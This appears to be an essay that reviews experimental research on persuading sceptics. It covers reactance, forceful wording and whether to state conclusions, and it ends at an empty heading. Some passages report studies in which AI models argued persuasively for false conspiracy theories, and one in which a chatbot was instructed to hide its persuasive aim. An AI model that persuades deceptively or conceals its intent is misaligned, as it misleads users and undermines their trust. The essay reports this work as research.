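# Persuading Intelligent Sceptics with Evidence Rather than Conclusions

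## What does the advice say, and what would have to be true for it to work?

Persuasion by evidence means trying to change what someone believes by showing them facts and arguments, rather than by appealing to authority, loyalty or fear. A common piece of advice for persuading an intelligent sceptic is to present the evidence and let the sceptic draw the conclusion. People who give this advice usually argue that people resist conclusions others push on them and hold on to those they reach themselves. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have tested ideas of this kind by experiment since the 1940s, though mostly one at a time.

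### Pascal, Franklin and a modern version

The idea is much older than the experiments. In the *Pensées*, notes published after he died in 1662, the French mathematician and religious writer Blaise Pascal wrote that people are usually more convinced by reasons they found themselves than by reasons others thought of. In the preceding fragment, he advises anyone correcting a mistaken person to find the side from which that person views the matter, since he is usually right from that side, admit this to him, and then show him the side on which he is wrong. Pascal attributes this to pride, because nobody takes offence at having failed to see everything, but people dislike having been mistaken.

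Benjamin Franklin gave a fuller account in the autobiography he began in 1771. As a youth he learned the Socratic method, in which one person asks questions until the other has conceded more than he meant to. Franklin became so good at it that, by his own admission, he won arguments that neither he nor his cause always deserved to win. He gradually gave the method up and kept only its modest phrasing, saying "I conceive" or "it appears to me" instead of "certainly" or "undoubtedly". Later, after a Quaker friend told him that he was overbearing in discussion, he made the habit a rule. When he thought someone was wrong, he first described the circumstances in which the opinion would be right, then said that the present case seemed to him different. He reported that conversations went more pleasantly and that people gave up their mistakes more easily.

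Pascal's corrector points out the error, and Franklin still told people that he disagreed, so neither man recommended keeping quiet about the conclusion. Franklin's questioning came closest to letting opponents reach the conclusion themselves, but he gave it up. His testimony is also weak evidence for the softer manner, because he was one unusually successful man looking back over decades, and he credited his influence to his reputation for integrity first and his way of speaking second. There is also no way to know how he would have fared if he had kept saying "undoubtedly".

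One modern version of the advice replaces argument with direct experience. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2024) reported a rule of thumb from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about artificial intelligence. He suggests that people should expect to spend about ten hours with AI, pushing through bad early answers, before they begin to see what it does and doesn't do. Someone who does this may come away less impressed than before.

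### Four claims that can come apart

The advice combines four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Pressing a conclusion on people provokes resistance. Psychologists call the motive behind this reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that a person feels is under threat.
2. A message persuades better when it leaves its conclusion unstated.
3. Beliefs that people work out for themselves, through what researchers call self-persuasion, are stronger and last longer than beliefs they take from others.
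4. Evidence can move intelligent people who disagree.

Imagine an economics columnist who writes that AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, cannot finish a day's professional work without constant correction. One of her readers has evidence to the contrary and wants to write to her. His firm has given an agent fifty jobs that would each have taken an employee about a day, and his records show that managers accepted most of the results with few or no changes.

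He could send the records alone. He could also state a conclusion by adding that they seem to contradict her column, or press it by adding that no reasonable person can go on denying what agents can do. If only the pressure provokes resistance, he has a reason to drop it but no reason to hide his conclusion. Advice to "let the evidence speak" tends not to distinguish stating a conclusion from pressing it.

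Some readers will also miss a conclusion that the writer leaves out. Suppose that 40 readers in 100 accept a conclusion when the writer states it, and that only 60 in 100 work it out from the evidence when the writer doesn't. (These numbers are invented.) Leaving it out then persuades as many readers as stating it only if 40 of those 60, or two thirds, accept it. In general, if *s* is the share of readers who accept a stated conclusion, *q* the share who work out an unstated one, and *a* the share of those who then accept it, leaving the conclusion out persuades more readers only when *q* × *a* is greater than *s*.

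The result depends a good deal on how much longer, if at all, readers keep a belief they worked out themselves. If half of those who accepted the stated conclusion had gone back to their old view after a month, while everyone who worked it out alone still believed it, the unstated version would need to persuade only 20 of its 60. The comparison also has to include all 100 readers, because those who see an unstated point are probably the ones who already leaned towards it. A high rate of acceptance among them may therefore have little to do with how the writer presented the evidence.

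All of this assumes that evidence can persuade the doubter. If intelligent people mainly use their intelligence to explain away facts they dislike, the wording hardly matters.

### What exactly is supposed to change

*Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (Albarracín and Zhou, 2025) defines a belief as a probability judgment, an attitude as an evaluation and a behaviour as an overt action. The columnist's belief might be that there is a 10% chance an agent can do a day's work unaided. Her attitude might be dislike of the companies that sell agents, and her behaviour is what she prints next week.

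The reader's records are directly relevant only to her belief. She could raise her estimate from 10% to 60%, still dislike the companies and never publish anything about it. If he judges by her next column, he will think he failed, even though his evidence changed her belief. Studies of persuasion also differ in whether they measure beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, and a method that changes one may not affect the others.

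### How researchers measure persuasion

To find out what a message does, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. The standard method is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who receives which message. Each group then has roughly the same number of stubborn people, clever people and well-informed people as the others, so any difference between the groups afterwards is due to either the message or chance. Chance matters less as the groups get larger.

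In *Just the Facts*, for example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing. An AI model restated each theory as a single sentence, and participants rated their "level of confidence that this statement is true" from 0 to 100, with 50 marked as uncertain. The second of the two experiments then randomly assigned 336 people to a conversation with an AI model that argued against the theory, 364 to a single written message from it, and 203 to a chat with it about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Everyone then rated their sentence again.

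The group that talked about cats and dogs shows how much ratings would fall without any attempt at persuasion. The researchers kept only people whose first rating was 50 or higher. Some of them will have picked an unusually high number that day and would have given a lower one the second time, whatever happened in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and without a comparison group it looks just like persuasion.

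In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them. They measured the effect as the difference in average agreement afterwards between these people and a control group that had no such conversation. For the leading models of the time, the effect was between about 9 and 12 percentage points.

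A shift of 10 points means, for instance, that readers who would have averaged 40 average 50 instead, though individual readers may move by different amounts. In a group of 100, the average also shifts by 10 if 20 people move by 50 points and the other 80 stay where they were. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports two average shifts that were similar in size but distributed differently. Participants each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and were randomly assigned to an AI model that argued for or against it. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points among those who heard the case for the theory and fell by an average of 12.1 among those who heard the case against it. But it fell by at least 40 points for 16% of those who heard the case against, and rose by that much for only 7% of those who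 heard the case for.

Other studies report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Funder and Ozer (2019) explain a simple way to picture it in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*. Suppose 100 people get one version of a letter, another 100 get a different version, and 100 of the 200 end up convinced. If *r* = 0, each version convinces 50. If *r* = 0.10, the better version convinces 55 and the worse one 45. For opinions that vary by degrees, a correction in Funder and Ozer's footnote brings this closer to 53 and 47.

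That is a small advantage, about the size of some familiar effects. Funder and Ozer cite estimates of 0.11 for the effect of antihistamines in relieving a runny nose and 0.10 for the extra persuasiveness of a speaker who seems credible. An advantage this small hardly matters for one letter to one columnist, but it might for a newspaper with a million readers.

An *r* of 0.10 and a gap of 10 points are different findings, and converting one into the other requires knowing how widely opinions vary. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an *r* of 0.10 between two equal-sized groups corresponds to a gap of about 5 points, and a gap of 10 points to an *r* of about 0.20. The 10 points also usually come from comparing a message with no message, while the correlations in research on wording come from comparing two versions of a message, so a small *r* is compatible with both versions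 persuading many people.

Single experiments measure small effects imprecisely. According to Funder and Ozer, a study of 400 people that finds *r* = 0.10 still cannot quite rule out an effect of zero. Researchers therefore pool many studies in a meta-analysis, which calculates the average effect and shows how much results differ between studies. The average may well be too high, because journals prefer to publish striking results.

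An average effect can also mislead someone writing one particular letter. The prediction interval is more useful for that purpose. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the range of true effects across all studies comparable to those in the analysis. Suppose that leaving the conclusion out had an average advantage of *r* = 0.10, with a prediction interval from −0.15 to 0.35. Leaving it out would help on average but do harm in some settings. Intervals about this wide are common in research on how to word a message, which is a reason to distrust any rule that one wording is always best.

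### The sceptic may be right

The reader could win the columnist's agreement, which has counted as success so far, and still be wrong. His fifty jobs may all have been software jobs, while her column was about professional work in general, so she could be wrong about programmers but right about auditors. He may also have started keeping records only after the agent began doing well. If she is right and he changes her mind, both of them will be worse informed even though his method worked.

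Experiments in which an AI model argued for or against conspiracy theories show that people's agreement is little evidence that a claim is true. Costello and colleagues had the participants' chosen theories fact-checked, and 91% were judged false, yet the model moved people towards them about as far as it moved others away. Feeling well informed did not protect people, since those the model misled rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 on a five-point scale) than did those who heard the opposing case (3.84). Hackenburg and colleagues found a related problem in politics, where the techniques that made AI models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate.

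A better test is whether a method moves people further when the claim is true than when it is false. In one experiment with an ordinary commercial model, Costello and his co-authors found almost no such difference. Belief in the theories rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for them and fell by 12.9 when it argued against them. In a later experiment, they told the model to use only accurate arguments. Arguing against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for them raised it by only 4.6. The instruction gave the truth a clear advantage, but the model could still mislead people, because carefully selected true statements can support a false conclusion.

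By this standard the columnist's reader has to be open to persuasion as well. Franklin warned that modest and sensible people, who dislike disputes, will probably leave a dogmatic speaker's error uncorrected. If the reader writes as though the matter were closed, the columnist may not reply, and he won't learn that she had auditors in mind.

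## When does pressing a conclusion provoke resistance?

If the columnist's reader tells her that no reasonable person can still deny what agents can do, he may make her less willing to agree with him. The standard explanation is the theory of psychological reactance, which the American psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966.

### Brehm's theory

Brehm described a sequence that begins with a freedom someone believes she has. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, explains that these freedoms include attitudes and emotions as well as actions, and that the person has to know about the freedom and feel able to use it. Next comes a threat, which is anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise and can include an attempt at persuasion. The threat arouses reactance, the urge to get the freedom back. The person may then act on that urge directly,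 by doing what she was told not to do, or indirectly, for instance by thinking less of whoever made the threat.

The columnist presumably believes she is free to make up her own mind about AI agents. Her reader's sentence limits that freedom by implying that she is unreasonable if she disagrees. She might respond by looking for flaws in his records, deciding he is a zealot, or writing a second, harsher column.

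Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, tested the theory on opinions. They recruited 99 women at Duke University and analysed the results of 90. Each student rated her agreement with 15 statements on 31-point scales, then learned that she and another student would write short essays on five of them, both taking the same side. She believed the other student would choose the side for the first essay, which was about ending federal aid to church-run schools. The experimenters then sent her a note supposedly from the other student. Some notes politely expressed a preference "if it's all right with you". Others began "I've decided we will both agree" or the equivalent for disagreeing. Every note named the side the student already favoured.

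On average, students who received the polite note moved 1.4 points further towards their own view, while those who received the blunt note and expected four more like it moved 4.2 points away from it. In the blunt-note group, 63% moved away, compared with 30% of the polite-note group. The blunt note had little effect on students who expected to choose for themselves from then on. They moved away by 0.3 points, which was not reliably different from the polite-note group. Students therefore backed away from opinions they already held when someone bluntly decided for them and they expected this to continue.

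This demonstration is clear but narrow. Each group had 30 students, they rated one issue, and the notes contained no arguments, whereas the columnist's reader would be sending evidence along with his pressure. Sensenig and Brehm thought outright reversals, known as boomerang effects, were uncommon in ordinary persuasion, because the message may contain good information, the speaker may seem expert, or the audience may not care much about the issue. They expected reactance mostly to weaken persuasion.

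### What makes reactance stronger

Brehm expected people to react more strongly when a freedom matters more to them and when the threat to it is more severe. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter on reactance theory, reports experimental support for the effects of severity and of a speaker's obvious intention to persuade. Other parts of the theory have been tested less. For example, Brehm also expected reactance to grow with the proportion of a person's freedoms under threat. One early study supported this and another did not, and there has been little research since.

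How sure people feel may matter as well. In a 2021 study that the chapter describes, controlling wording aroused the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. Among those who felt uncertain, controlling wording aroused no more reactance than supportive wording. If that holds for opinions in print, pressing a conclusion would provoke more resistance from a confident columnist than from a hesitant one.

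Resistance also depends on timing. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, cite research showing that people react more strongly just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards. They connect this with Brehm's later work on motivation, in which people put in little effort when a goal is very easy or impossible. Before a restriction takes effect, people can still resist it, so they have a reason to try.

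Some people also seem quicker to resist than others. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory rather than voluntary aroused more reactance only in people who scored high on a questionnaire about this tendency. Psychologists disagree about whether such questionnaires measure a stable trait, and the columnist's reader cannot give her a questionnaire anyway.

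### How researchers measure it

Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance directly. For decades researchers inferred it from the outcome, so they could attribute a message's failure to reactance without further evidence. In 2005 the communication researchers Dillard and Shen tried to measure it separately, using messages about flossing and student drinking. They tested whether reactance is anger, counter-arguing, both working separately, or a blend of the two. The blend fitted their data best, and most later researchers have adopted it.

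In one method of measuring resistance, people who have just read a message rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated it made them. They also write down what they were thinking as they read. Research assistants split these notes into single thoughts, discard feelings and irrelevant remarks, and count the negative thoughts that remain. A separate scale measures perceived threat, because a message can annoy people for other reasons, such as bad grammar. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* lists the scale's items, including "The message tried to make a decision for me" and "The message tried to pressure me".

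Counts of negative thoughts are hard to interpret when the argument is about a fact, because a negative thought may be a sound objection. Suppose the columnist looks through the fifty job records and thinks, "These are all software jobs." A research assistant would count that as a negative thought, although it may be the best objection available, and the columnist might have thought it however politely the reader wrote. Randomly assigning people to a forceful or a mild version of the same message shows whether the wording produces extra negative thoughts, but not whether those thoughts are sound objections or poor excuses.

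### How much does forceful wording cost?

Two meta-analyses published in 2025 pooled the experiments on forceful wording. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes what the studies compared. The forceful versions used words such as "must", made absolute claims, added exclamation marks or told readers that they had no choice. The mild versions used words such as "could" and "consider". People who read forceful messages felt a greater threat to their freedom. Those who felt a greater threat reported more anger and negative thoughts, and those who reported more of these were less persuaded. The link between these reactions and persuasion was fairly weak, and results varied widely between studies. Messages that combined more of the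 forceful features did not reliably provoke stronger reactions than messages with fewer.

Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, drew on 146 effect sizes in 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Forceful wording raised reactance (*r* = 0.20 overall, 0.21 for anger and 0.17 for negative thoughts). Angrier people were less persuaded by the message (*r* = −0.23), as were people with more negative thoughts (*r* = −0.18). Stressing the benefits of acting rather than the drawbacks of not acting made no measurable difference to reactance.

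Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives*, the press release for this research, adds that reactance was stronger when messages consisted only of text, as most letters do, and when they were about habitual behaviour. It also claims that forceful language drives audiences to do the opposite of what they are told, but the correlations show only that angrier people were less persuaded, which could be true even if all of them moved a little in the intended direction.

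Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion. For anger, 0.21 × −0.23 is about −0.05. For negative thoughts, 0.17 × −0.18 is about −0.03. Anger and negative thoughts overlap, so adding the two results would probably count some of the same resistance twice, and even the sum is only −0.08. If 200 people read a mild letter, 200 read a forceful one, and half of all 400 are convinced, an *r* of −0.05 means that the mild letter convinces 105 people and the forceful one 95.

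This calculation assumes that anger causes people to reject the message. Some of the correlation probably arises because people who disagree from the start are both angrier and harder to persuade. If so, forceful wording does less harm than calculated. The calculation also assumes that forceful wording works only through reactance, but it might also help by making the writer sound confident, or do further harm by making him sound rude. The two links come from different sets of comparisons, so they may not both hold for the same people and topics.

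A direct comparison avoids these assumptions. *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) covered 25,718 people in 89 countries. One group read a message that made demands and relied on shame. Another read one that acknowledged how hard distancing was, explained the reasons for it and offered options. A third group read no message. The considerate message left people feeling slightly less defiant than the demanding one (a partial correlation of about −0.06), but the two groups did not differ meaningfully in how much they intended to keep their distance over the next week or the next six months. The demanding message also did not leave people more defiant than no message at all. Most participants were already keeping their distance and had heard many such appeals, which limited the effect any message could have. Still, the result is roughly what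 one would expect if forceful wording backfires, but only slightly.

### Does it apply to beliefs about facts?

Most of this research is about behaviour such as smoking, drinking and vaccination, whereas the reader writing to the columnist wants to change what the columnist believes. Brehm meant his theory to cover beliefs as well. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists three freedoms that a persuader can threaten: to hold a particular attitude or behave in a particular way, to change it, and to avoid committing oneself to any position. The reader threatens the third by demanding that the columnist move from "agents can't do this" to "they can". She may resist that demand even if she would willingly move to "I'm not sure".

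The two cases may also differ. A smoker who resists advice keeps a pleasure and an addiction, while the columnist keeps only an opinion, which nobody can stop her holding in private. People probably feel free to differ only on questions they regard as open; few would feel threatened by someone who insisted that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. If so, reactance should be most likely when one side thinks the facts have settled a question and the other doesn't.

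The closest large body of evidence comes from experiments that told Americans how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Several researchers found that such messages aroused reactance in conservatives, though others disputed this. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found that the messages moved views towards the scientists' position by 0.09 standard deviations, or a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. About half of the measurements concerned factual beliefs (whether the climate is changing and whether humans are the cause), and the rest were mostly about risk and policy.

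The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for liberals and 0.06 for conservatives. The difference could easily be due to chance, although 20 samples are too few to rule out a modest real difference. The 95% confidence interval for conservatives ran from almost exactly zero to 0.13, so there was no sign that the messages backfired on average, though they may have annoyed some conservatives.

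These messages contained a fact about scientists but no demand to agree with them. The results are therefore good evidence that people can hear an unwelcome factual claim without shifting their views against it, but little evidence of how people would react if "stop the denial" were added to the same claim.

### When people know that someone is trying to persuade them

The columnist's reader might try to avoid resistance by hiding that he wants to change her mind. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment on the effect of revealing such an aim. The researchers had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The researchers randomly assigned 509 people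 to see no notice on the screen around the conversation, 494 to see a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated, and 497 to see the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including its assigned position and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot had no information about which notice each person saw.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the group without a notice, by 13.1 in the group with the label and by 6.3 in the group that saw the instructions. The label probably made no difference because nearly everyone already knew that they were talking to an AI. Every group had a persuasive conversation, so the differences between groups are more informative than the rises themselves. After statistical adjustment, seeing the instructions reduced the rise by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

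It is less clear that the cause was reactance. People who saw the instructions argued back more in their heads (by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale) and found the conversation more manipulative (by 0.62), but they were not reliably angrier, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in all three groups. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* treats concern about deception as a separate motive from threats to freedom. Suspicion seems the better description, because these people had just read that the chatbot was instructed to conceal what it was doing.

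Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their notice revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. An honest "I'd like to change your mind about this" might provoke much less resistance. They also cite earlier work suggesting that disclosure matters little when the aim is already obvious, as it is in a letter that disputes a column. A persuader who hides his aim also risks the sceptic finding out.

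Less persuasion is not necessarily a worse result. The chatbot used the most effective instructions from the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy, so it may have deserved some extra suspicion. To know whether that suspicion helped, we would need to check whether people became warier of the chatbot's false statements than of its true ones.

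In the experiment, the less people had supported a policy beforehand, the more anger and counter-arguing they reported. This would be expected if disagreement itself produces resistance, and is a reason to think that the correlation of −0.23 overstates how much anger harms persuasion.

### Can a persuader give the freedom back?

If people resist because they feel their freedom is threatened, a persuader could try telling them they are free to refuse. In the best-known version, someone asks a stranger for bus fare and adds "but you are free to accept or refuse". According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies of more than 22,000 people found that such phrases doubled the chance that people said yes. "But obviously do not feel obliged" worked just as well, and the effect was weaker when the request was not made face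 to face.

Later work has made this look much less secure. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, analysed 52 experiments and again found a sizeable average effect, 0.44 standard deviations. But in the only seven studies they judged to be at low risk of bias, the effect was 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. They also estimated that only about 6% of studies like these should produce a statistically significant result, compared with about 5% at the usual threshold if the technique had no effect. Seven studies are too few to show that the technique doesn't work, but the doubling is no longer believable as a general rule.

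Even if the phrase works on requests, it may not work on beliefs. A stranger who says "you are free to refuse" releases people from a social obligation to help. The columnist has no obligation to agree with her reader, so telling her she is free to disagree gives her nothing new.

Health researchers have ended messages with a longer version, such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Reynolds-Tylus describes three tests. Students who read such a postscript after a message about exercise felt less threatened than students who read a neutral one. In a study of recycling, the postscript helped when the message was forceful but made no difference when it was mild. It didn't help in radio advertisements about organ donation, though that version was under ten words long and the earlier ones were over fifty. The recycling result suggests that a postscript mainly reduces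 the resistance caused by forceful wording, in which case it is simpler to word the message mildly.

Offering a choice between actions seems to help too. People felt less threatened when a message about saving energy or water let them pick from five suggestions than when it told them to follow all five. Choice is harder to offer with a factual claim, because the columnist can't pick the version of the records that suits her. Schumpe and Leander suggest finding out what purpose an attitude serves and offering another way to serve it. If the columnist is sceptical partly because she wants to protect her readers from sales talk, the letter could point out that accurate figures would help her do that.

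Giving reasons is the remedy that best suits an argument about facts, because the persuader wants to convey the reasons anyway. But the evidence that reasons reduce reactance is weaker than it seems, because the considerate message in the 89-country experiment combined reasons with sympathy and a choice of actions, and the results don't show which of these lowered defiance. Reasons are worth including mainly because they may persuade.

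### Clear wording and controlling wording

Reynolds-Tylus notes that researchers often define freedom-threatening language by how explicit it is, and he argues that explicit messages are inherently threatening. But the phrases in these experiments, such as "you must" and "it is impossible to deny", both make a point explicit and convey that readers have no say in the matter. A writer can do either without the other, as four possible sentences from the letter to the columnist show.

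| | Leaves the judgement to her | Tries to take it from her |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear point** | "I think these records show that agents can do this kind of work." | "You have to admit that agents can do this kind of work." |
| **Unclear point** | "You may find these records interesting." | "You can't go on ignoring records like these." |

*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) comes close to comparing the two sentences in the top row. In April 2021, 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19 read a post that seemed to come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One version began "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine" and the other "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine". Both made their point obvious. Readers of the forceful version felt a greater threat to their freedom (3.97 on a seven-point scale, against 3.09). Readers who felt more threatened were angrier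 and had more negative thoughts, and those reactions went with less favourable attitudes to the vaccines. The researchers estimated that this chain of effects lowered attitudes by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. That figure may be too high, because they measured attitudes only afterwards, and some readers may have been angry because they already disliked the vaccines.

For half of the participants, the post also included a joke about surviving the ball pit at an arcade. Those who found it funny showed less reactance, but on balance the joke made matters worse, perhaps because it seemed flippant about their worries.

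Other experiments are harder to interpret. In one from 2003, teenagers who saw an implicit anti-smoking message were less inclined to smoke than those who saw an explicit one. Implicit messages in this research often add words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" as well as being less direct, so their gentler tone could account for the whole difference. To test whether leaving the conclusion unstated helps, researchers have to keep the tone the same and vary only whether the message states it.

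Softening words can also mislead. If the reader is nearly certain about software jobs, "perhaps" understates his confidence, and the columnist may reasonably give his evidence less weight than it deserves. He could instead write that he is confident about software and doesn't know about auditing, which gives her his view without telling her to agree.

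## Does leaving the conclusion unstated persuade better?

Even if the reader doesn't pressure the columnist, he still has to decide whether to state his conclusion or send only the records. To find out which works better, researchers write a message, delete the sentences that state its conclusion, and randomly assign people to the full or shortened version. The rest of the text, including its tone, stays the same.

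### Experiments with and without the conclusion

Some of the early interest in the question came from psychotherapy. In 1947 the psychologist Carl Rogers wrote that therapy became harder when someone in authority told a patient what governed his behaviour, and that patients changed only when they discovered for themselves that they could see things differently. If persuasion works like therapy, leaving the conclusion unstated should persuade better.

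Hovland and Mandell found in 1952 that college students changed their opinions more when a message stated its conclusion than when it left the conclusion out. The message supposedly came from either a university economist or the head of a large importing firm. Cruz (1991), in *Factors Affecting the Suasory Force of Implicit and Explicit Conclusions*, calculated the difference as *r* = 0.24. If half of all the students had ended up convinced, that would be about 62 in 100 with the conclusion and 38 in 100 without it.

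Later experiments mostly found a much smaller effect. Cruz combined six experiments, including Hovland and Mandell's, with 1,423 people in total, and got an average of *r* = 0.08 in favour of stating the conclusion. Leaving it out was not more persuasive in any of the six. Without Hovland and Mandell's experiment and a study of only 52 students, the average falls to about 0.04. The largest of the six, with 428 Air Force recruits, found almost no difference (0.01).

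The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe then reviewed a larger set of studies in 1997 and again in 2002, and summarised the second review in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Across 17 studies, messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive than the same messages without it, by about *r* = 0.10. In another 18 studies, every message stated a conclusion, but some stated it more specifically, for example by giving detailed rather than general advice on dental care. The more specific versions were more persuasive, also by about 0.10. Cruz's 1998 meta-analysis of a different set of studies also favoured stated conclusions.

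The average is therefore small but fairly well supported, and it contradicts the advice. It may be a little too high for arguments about facts, because some of the conclusions in these studies were recommendations, such as using condoms to prevent AIDS, and a recommendation may add something to the evidence. The conclusion of the letter to the columnist adds less, because the records already imply it.

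### Why a stated conclusion might help

Hovland and Mandell offered two explanations. One was that people may miss an unstated point or draw a different conclusion, even the opposite one. The other was that a speaker who leaves the conclusion out seems to be hiding something. But Linder and Worchel later argued that stating a conclusion makes a speaker less credible, because he then appears to have an interest in the outcome.

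Cruz tested these ideas on 176 undergraduates, who read short editorials about legalising marijuana and about replacing their university's quarters with semesters. The full version of the marijuana editorial argued, among other things, that criminals profit from selling illegal drugs and that legalising marijuana would therefore weaken organised crime. A second version left out every statement of the conclusion, and a third also left out every mention of marijuana. Cruz's implicit versions contained no intermediate conclusions, whereas those in earlier studies may have kept some, because researchers rarely described their messages precisely enough to tell.

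Students understood what the author wanted better when the editorial was more explicit, and the better they understood it, the stronger they thought the author's position was. Students who thought the position was stronger also moved slightly further towards it on marijuana (a path coefficient, which is read much like a correlation, of 0.14), but not on semesters (0.02). Cruz thought the semesters result was due to a third of the students giving the author's position the highest possible score, which left little variation to measure. The overall advantage of stating the conclusion was only 0.08 on marijuana and 0.04 on semesters. Stating it made no measurable difference to how credible students found the author, which counts against both Linder and Worchel's idea and the idea that an author who leaves the conclusion out seems to be hiding something.

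Confusion is therefore the better supported explanation, but the Air Force study counts against it. The recruits also understood the conclusion better when it was stated, yet stating it made little difference to their attitudes, so readers can understand a writer's view without being persuaded by it.

If the records came without a conclusion, the columnist could draw several of her own. She might decide that the jobs were easy, or that the firm's managers were lenient. She might also think the reader was claiming that agents can do any professional work, which would be easier to dismiss than his actual view. If he states his claim, she can at least check his records against it.

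### The case for an open ending

The best evidence for leaving the conclusion out comes from advertising. In 1991 Sawyer and Howard found that razor advertisements that left the conclusion open were more persuasive to involved readers (those with a reason to pay attention). *When the product is complex, does the advertisement's conclusion matter?* (2000) repeated the experiment with 211 students and got the same result for the same razor.

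Kardes's 1988 study of advertisements for a compact disc player is often cited alongside this one, but it provides weaker support. Kardes told some readers that they would probably own a player sooner than they thought, to give them a reason to read closely. Those readers rated the player 5.65 when the advertisement omitted conclusions and 5.54 when it stated them. Readers who weren't told this rated it 4.88 and 5.21, respectively. Each figure is the average of only 48 people. Kardes concluded that omitting conclusions put off only the readers who weren't told this, but Cruz reanalysed the figures and found that even that pattern could easily have been due to chance. O'Keefe also objected that the study varied how specific the supporting arguments were without varying the overall conclusion.

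Cruz suggested in 1998 that advertisements might be an exception because they are short and everyone knows that the conclusion is to buy the product. In the formula from the first section, *q*, the share of readers who work out the conclusion, is then close to 1. Leaving the conclusion out barely reduces understanding, so even a slight dislike of being told what to think could make the advertisement more persuasive without it.

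This reasoning might apply to the columnist. If a letter begins by disputing her column, she already knows which side the writer is on. Her job also requires her to be suspicious of sales talk. Martin and Strong (2016) found in *The trustworthy brand* that people alert to marketing tactics preferred advertisements that compared two brands and let them decide which was better. People less alert showed no preference. The difference seemed to depend on how much they trusted the brand.

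There are two reasons to doubt that the result carries over. First, when researchers repeated the razor experiment with a more complicated product, a compact disc player, the open ending kept its advantage on only one of four measures, whether people intended to buy. Fifty job records are probably closer in complexity to the compact disc player than to the razor. Second, Martin and Strong's participants were judging companies that wanted their money. The columnist may well distrust her correspondent if he sells agents, but he has less of a sales motive if he only uses them.

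### Do intelligent or opposed readers prefer to work it out?

The advice is usually about intelligent sceptics, so an average across all audiences may not apply to them. O'Keefe recounts in *Standpoint explicitness and persuasive effect* that textbooks long made a similar exception. They suggested that stating a conclusion may be unnecessary, or even harmful, when the audience is intelligent or already favourable, because such people are able or willing to reach it unaided. The textbooks typically based this on two or three studies, although many more existed.

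By that reasoning, a sceptic's intelligence is a reason to leave the conclusion out, because she can draw it herself, but her scepticism is a reason to state it, because she may not want to. Popular advice treats scepticism as a reason to leave the conclusion out, on the theory that someone who disagrees will resist a conclusion less if she reaches it herself.

Three experiments in Cruz's review compared people who initially favoured a message's position with people who initially opposed it. Among the Air Force recruits, the 340 initial opponents averaged 2.91 afterwards when the conclusion was stated and 2.82 when it wasn't, with higher scores meaning a more favourable attitude. In a 1957 study, Fine found no difference among opponents either. In a 1965 study by Weiss and Steenbock, opponents responded better to a stated conclusion, though there were only 47 of them. Results for people who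 were initially favourable differed across the three studies, but opponents did not respond better to an unstated conclusion in any of them.

There is less evidence on intelligence. Hovland and Mandell gave their participants aptitude tests, as did the researchers who studied the recruits, and neither team reported that stating the conclusion worked differently for more able participants. Hovland and Mandell noted that their college students may have been too similar in ability for a difference to appear. In the razor and disc-player experiment, accounting for students' ability to follow the more complicated advertisement changed the results very little.

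O'Keefe looked for the same patterns across his 17 studies and found no sign that education, intellectual ability or initial opinion changed the advantage of a stated conclusion. The studies are few and mostly small, and a well-educated student is a poor stand-in for a columnist who has covered a subject for years, so some audiences may still respond differently. But the available experiments don't show that intelligent opponents are an exception.

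### What advisers can and can't promise

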